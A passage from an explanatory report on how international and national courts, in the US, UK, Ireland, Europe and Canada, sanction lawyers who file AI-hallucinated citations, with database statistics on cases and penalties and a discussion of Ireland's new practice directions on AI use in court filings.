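| UN Dispute and Appeals Tribunals | — | None found | Costs for abuse of process |
| Investor-State arbitration | — | None found | Costs; exclusion from the case, at least for a conflict of interest |
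| Qatar International Court | Directive issued after the incident | Yes | Found intentional misconduct |

Among these bodies, only the European Court of Human Rights and the ICC clearly have the power to exclude a lawyer from future cases. The European Court probably has this power because its caseload is large, so a lawyer removed from one case may have others pending there. A private lawyer who appears before the ICJ may not do so again for years.

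None of these courts seems to have a duty to tell the others about a lawyer it has excluded. Obreja wanted future rules to settle how a ban in one place should affect a lawyer's right to appear elsewhere. Such rules would be hard to apply to the Romanian lawyer, because the Strasbourg Court has not published her name. If she brought a case in Luxembourg, the judges there would probably not know about the exclusion unless she or her opponent mentioned it. Her opponent probably would not know either, unless it was the Romanian Government, which received the decision.

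In early December 2026 the exclusion was only three weeks old, so other courts had had little time to respond to it. The Caribbean direction and the Luxembourg charter both predate it. A court that wants to write its own rule can use the Strasbourg press release as a list of conduct to forbid.

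## How national courts punish the same fault

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had identified 2,334 court cases involving AI hallucinations by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). National judges' responses in these cases have ranged from accepting an apology to suspending the lawyer indefinitely.

### What the database counts

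Charlotin started the database in April 2025, when he realised how little data there was on hallucinations in legal work. He finds decisions through referrals and targeted searches and uses software to extract and tag the details.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which the judges discuss AI in more than a passing reference and find or imply that someone relied on hallucinated material. An accusation by the other side is not enough. Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed, an exception he calls a judgment call.

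Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases worldwide involve people who represent themselves. Exact figures are available only for the United States. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries on 12 October. Of these, 885 (59%) involved people without a lawyer and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The rest involved experts, judges, prosecutors and others.

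Not every entry in the total represents a punished lawyer. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, only 116 record a professional sanction. An overlapping group of 158 record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000, though some of those sums are the other side's legal fees rather than fines. Many entries are just warnings.

The database also can't show how common the fault is. Judges miss some false citations and ignore others, and nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. About two-thirds of the entries are American, but Charlotin says American court records are easier to search. The share is therefore poor evidence that American lawyers are more careless than Romanian ones. He doubts that hallucinations are a major problem, and told Robert there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

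### Warnings, fines and referrals

The problem became famous in June 2023 with *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim in New York. Two lawyers filed at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the judge and the airline's lawyers questioned the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000 in total. They also had to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

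The Irish Court of Appeal issued only a warning in *Guerin v O'Doherty* (2026). The defendant in this defamation case, who had no lawyer, used AI to write her submissions, which cited some cases that did not exist. The plaintiff's lawyers wasted time looking for them. The judges accepted that she did not know the cases were invented and did not intend to mislead anyone. They drew no adverse conclusion because there was no guidance for people without lawyers when she prepared the submissions, but they warned that courts could punish such conduct in future.

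Caroline Costello, the court's president, rejected every ground of the defendant's appeal before she discussed AI. The judgment therefore does not support the claim in McCann FitzGerald's *Practice Direction HC142* that the invented cases were one of the reasons the defendant lost. Costello also provisionally thought that the defendant should pay the plaintiff's costs, but because the appeal had failed, not because of the AI.

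In continental Europe, the Czech Constitutional Court fined a lawyer whose complaint mixed invented and misinterpreted decisions. This is probably the national case closest to the Romanian lawyer's observations. A fine is much lighter than a two-year exclusion, but the European Court of Human Rights has no clear power to fine a lawyer. The Austrian Supreme Court and the tribunal in Grenoble seem to have been more lenient still, responding to AI-generated filings with critical remarks.

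English judges tend to leave the punishment to the profession. In June 2025, the High Court gave a joint judgment on the lawyers' conduct in two cases, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*. *Where two worlds collide* (Campbell and Gillan, 2026) summarises both. In *Ayinde*, a pupil barrister (a trainee) had signed a document that cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI. The judges thought she had either used it without checking the result or deliberately cited invented cases. They referred her to her regulator. They also thought her conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings, but did not start any, partly because she was so junior.

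In *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor cited 45 authorities, of which 18 did not exist. Several others did not contain the passages he quoted or did not support his points. One of the invented decisions was attributed to the judge handling the case. The solicitor said he had relied on research by his client, who had used public AI tools among other sources. The High Court rejected this excuse because a lawyer is responsible for whatever he puts before a court, whoever did the research. It also referred him to his regulator.

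### Removal and suspension

American judges more often impose the penalty themselves. In Massachusetts, a federal judge found "inaccurate and fictitious" citations in three filings by a California lawyer in an insurance dispute. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that the judge removed him from the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. The order resembles a removal under Strasbourg's Rule 36 § 4 (c), but adds a payment toward costs.

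*Miller v. Regions Bank*, decided in Alabama in May 2026, involved only four false quotations, all attributed to real authorities. When the federal court ordered the lawyer to produce his ChatGPT history, he deleted his account. The judge assumed that the history would have counted against him, reprimanded him publicly, removed him from the case, referred him to the licensing authorities and suspended him from that federal district for six months. The court made clear that it was punishing him for the false material, his failure to check it, his lack of candour and the destroyed evidence, not merely for using AI.

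On 3 June 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, suspended two California immigration lawyers for six months and fined them $2,500 each. In the deportation case *Lnu v. Blanche*, they had filed briefs containing hallucinated citations. The lawyers said unlicensed writers had drafted the briefs and admitted that they had not vetted the citations. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations*, the judges called this an "extraordinary confession" and no excuse. They also noted that the lawyers had filed a motion to correct the brief without disclosing the use of AI or apologising. The penalty might have been lighter if they had done both.

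After the Ninth Circuit's suspension, the Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the US Department of Justice, took four weeks to suspend one of the two lawyers from practice before the board, the immigration courts and the Department of Homeland Security. Mullane (2026), writing for the board in *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney*, later confirmed the suspension and set the same six-month period. The board could act quickly because the Ninth Circuit's decision, unlike the Strasbourg exclusion, was public and named the lawyer.

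| Decision | Length | Work it stops | Reported dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, November 2023 | A year and a day, of which 90 days served | Legal practice in Colorado | Yes, he falsely blamed an intern |
| *Miller*, May 2026 | Six months | Cases in one federal district | Yes, he destroyed evidence |
| *Lnu*, June 2026 | Six months | Cases in the Ninth Circuit | Yes, about the use of AI |
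| Ohio, November 2026 | Indefinite | Legal practice in Ohio | Yes, and other violations |
| Strasbourg, November 2026 | Two years | Cases before the European Court of Human Rights | None |

The Romanian lawyer's two-year exclusion is four times as long as the suspensions in *Miller* and *Lnu*, and she is the only lawyer in the table whose judges reported no dishonesty. Both facts support the view that her exclusion was severe. The Ohio penalty is harsher but hard to compare, because that lawyer had also neglected clients and owes more than $647,000 in court judgments, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

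Although the Romanian lawyer's two-year exclusion is longer, she may well have lost less income. A lawyer in Iași who cannot appear in Strasbourg can keep nearly all her other work, whereas an immigration lawyer barred from the Ninth Circuit and the immigration courts loses most of their livelihood for six months.

In September 2026, a British tribunal faced a problem similar to Strasbourg's when a lawyer licensed abroad filed false citations, and it banned the lawyer. Dino (2026), in *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*, attributes the ban to a repeated failure to verify AI-assisted submissions. The two bans suggest that judges may be quicker to exclude a lawyer when they cannot rely on a local regulator to act, although two cases are weak evidence.

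### What makes a penalty heavier or lighter

A lawyer's honesty after the fault is discovered seems to matter more than anything else. In February 2026, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and wrote that she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. In July, a Canadian tribunal temporarily suspended a lawyer after finding that she had lied about using ChatGPT. Mach (2026), in *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer's license after finding she lied*, describes this as possibly the first Canadian suspension connected with AI.

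The English case of *Tobosaru and Tofan*, also in July, had the opposite outcome. Submissions prepared for the Crown Prosecution Service cited two authorities that did not exist. The reviewers and counsel missed the error, but the other side noticed it. The prosecutors apologised, explained what had gone wrong and took steps to prevent it from happening again. The court accepted this and recorded the episode as a warning to others.

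The Romanian lawyer was fairly candid by these standards. She described the errors too mildly, but that is much less serious than deleting a ChatGPT account.

An incomplete correction can make things worse. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers in Oregon deleted the fake cases from a document but kept the statements of law those cases were cited to support. The judge called this a coverup. The case ended with $110,204.38 in penalties and fees, the largest sum Vaquill found for an American case involving a lawyer. An honest correction has to withdraw the argument too, unless the lawyer can find a real case to support it.

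The number of errors is a poor guide to the penalty. Four false quotations led to a suspension in Alabama, while 18 invented cases led to a referral in England. A Florida appeals court fined a lawyer and referred the lawyer to the bar after finding at least 46 hallucinations in the lawyer's filings, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. The number probably matters more as evidence of how the lawyer worked, since one false citation may be a slip but a lawyer who files 46 cannot have checked much.

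Repetition across several filings counts more clearly toward a heavier penalty, as in the Massachusetts removal and the British ban. It suggests that a warning or a small fine would not be enough. The Strasbourg Chamber also relied on repetition, but only within one set of observations.

The harm caused by false citations usually affects how much the lawyer has to pay. A federal judge in New York ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that he had given those lawyers the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money themselves. National judges can make a lawyer pay for the hours the other side lost, but in the Romanian case most of the lost hours were the Court's own.

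High stakes do not always lead to a heavy penalty. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over police testimony invented by ChatGPT in an appeal against a murder conviction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Invented testimony in a murder appeal is surely more dangerous for the client than an invented precedent in an insurance dispute.

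### Whether penalties deter

Cases kept increasing despite penalties in the first two and a half years after *Mata*. Vaquill counted 4 American entries involving lawyers for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to early October. The whole database grew from 149 cases to 690 between June and December 2025. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) argues that better detection alone does not explain the rise, because people would then have found many more old cases too. This is a good argument that the rise is real, but it does not prove that penalties have no effect. Far more lawyers were using AI by 2025, and the increase might have been even steeper without *Mata*.

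The number of recorded cases in the United Kingdom also kept rising after *Ayinde*. Lee (2026) counted 76 confirmed or suspected cases by 3 September 2026 in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, and *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) put his total at 100 eight weeks later. A stricter search of published judgments from England and Wales by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026).

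The number of cases worldwide may have started to fall in 2026. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Part of this decline is probably due to Charlotin finding some decisions late. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but had only 117 for the entire fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries were older decisions. The counts for recent quarters will therefore probably rise.

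If the decline is real, better models and tools could explain it, and Charlotin considers them the main cause. Lawyers may also be checking more because they fear penalties. The totals cannot separate the two explanations.

Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* gives some reason to doubt the first explanation. It presents the ChatGPT experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which GPT-5.1 produced more false citations than the earlier GPT-4o models. But models released since that experiment, which stopped with those of late 2025, may be much better, and lawyers may also have switched to tools that search a database.

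Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves could help show whether the threat of professional discipline deters false citations. Better models should reduce false citations by both groups, but only lawyers face suspension or referral to the bar. If the number of cases involving lawyers fell faster, that would be some evidence of deterrence. The database records the date of each decision and who used the AI, so anyone could make this comparison, but nobody seems to have published one.

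Penalties may also work badly here because a lawyer who trusts a chatbot does not think she is taking a risk, so a harsher penalty gives her no reason to behave differently. Publicity about penalties can still teach lawyers that chatbots invent cases. Naming the lawyer or publishing the judgment does this better than an anonymous two-page press release, but the main lesson, to open every case before citing it, fits in a headline.

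### Ireland's preventive rules

Irish judges have tried to stop false citations before they reach a court. David Barniville, the President of the High Court, issued Practice Direction HC 142 on 29 July 2026. Costello issued CA 16 for the Court of Appeal on 11 August, and both took effect on 1 September.

HC 142 covers all documents in civil proceedings produced after that date, including pleadings, submissions, witness statements and expert reports. It applies to lawyers, parties, witnesses, experts and anyone else required to give the court documents. Arthur Cox (2026) notes that people without a lawyer have the same duties of accuracy and candour as everyone else. The defendant in *Guerin* escaped criticism because there was no guidance at the time, but people in her position can no longer rely on that excuse.

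Everyone must check that AI output is current, complete, accurate and relevant. For legal sources, they must confirm that each case, statute, book or article exists and supports the point. A human must control the check, and asking the same or another chatbot is not enough. But McCann FitzGerald explains that users may read an original source stored inside an AI tool. This exception is sensible because many legal databases now have AI built in, and a judgment's text is the same wherever a lawyer opens it.

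In Ireland's High Court, anyone who cannot fully verify AI material must say so, according to *Irish High Court issues Practice Direction on use of GenAI* (Finn, 2026). This should help people without access to a legal database. A lawyer would find it harder to explain filing something she could not check.

The rules on disclosure are less strict than those in *Guerin*, where Costello said that anyone who used AI for research should always tell the court and the other side. Under HC 142 and CA 16, they have to do so only if the court asks. Costello dropped her own rule within five months, but the judgment still stands, so a cautious lawyer in the Court of Appeal might disclose anyway. Some Irish tribunals go further. Campbell and Gillan report that the International Protection Appeals Tribunal, which hears asylum appeals, requires disclosure even if AI wrote only part of the submissions.

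The rules differ for evidence, where witnesses must declare that AI did not generate the substance of their statement. The Courts Service's *Guidance on using AI in court proceedings* gives the wording of the declaration, which rules out even "rephrasing the evidence". Spell-checking is allowed, but it may be hard to distinguish from rephrasing because many spell-checkers now offer to rewrite whole sentences. Experts may use AI in their reports if they disclose how.

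Under HC 142, a party who finds a mistake in the other side's document should also first raise it with them, and go to the court only if they do not respond properly within a reasonable time. Parties who find a mistake in their own document must tell everyone without delay, explain it and file a corrected version, normally at their own expense. This gives lawyers a reason to admit mistakes early, which judges seem to reward anyway.

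The court can respond to a breach by ordering costs, disregarding the document, or striking out the claim or defence. Lawyers also risk a referral to the Legal Services Regulatory Authority or their professional body, and may have to pay costs personally. Striking out a claim punishes the client, so judges will presumably reserve it for people who misled the court themselves. When the lawyer is at fault, a personal costs order is more appropriate because the lawyer pays it.

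The directions are only three months old, so it is too early to know whether they work. Other jurisdictions disagree about whether such rules are needed. Florida's court rules now require filings to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The federal appeals court that decided *Fletcher* considered requiring a certificate about AI and declined. In June 2026, a working group of the Civil Justice Council in England and Wales reported a strong consensus that lawyers' existing duties are sufficient.
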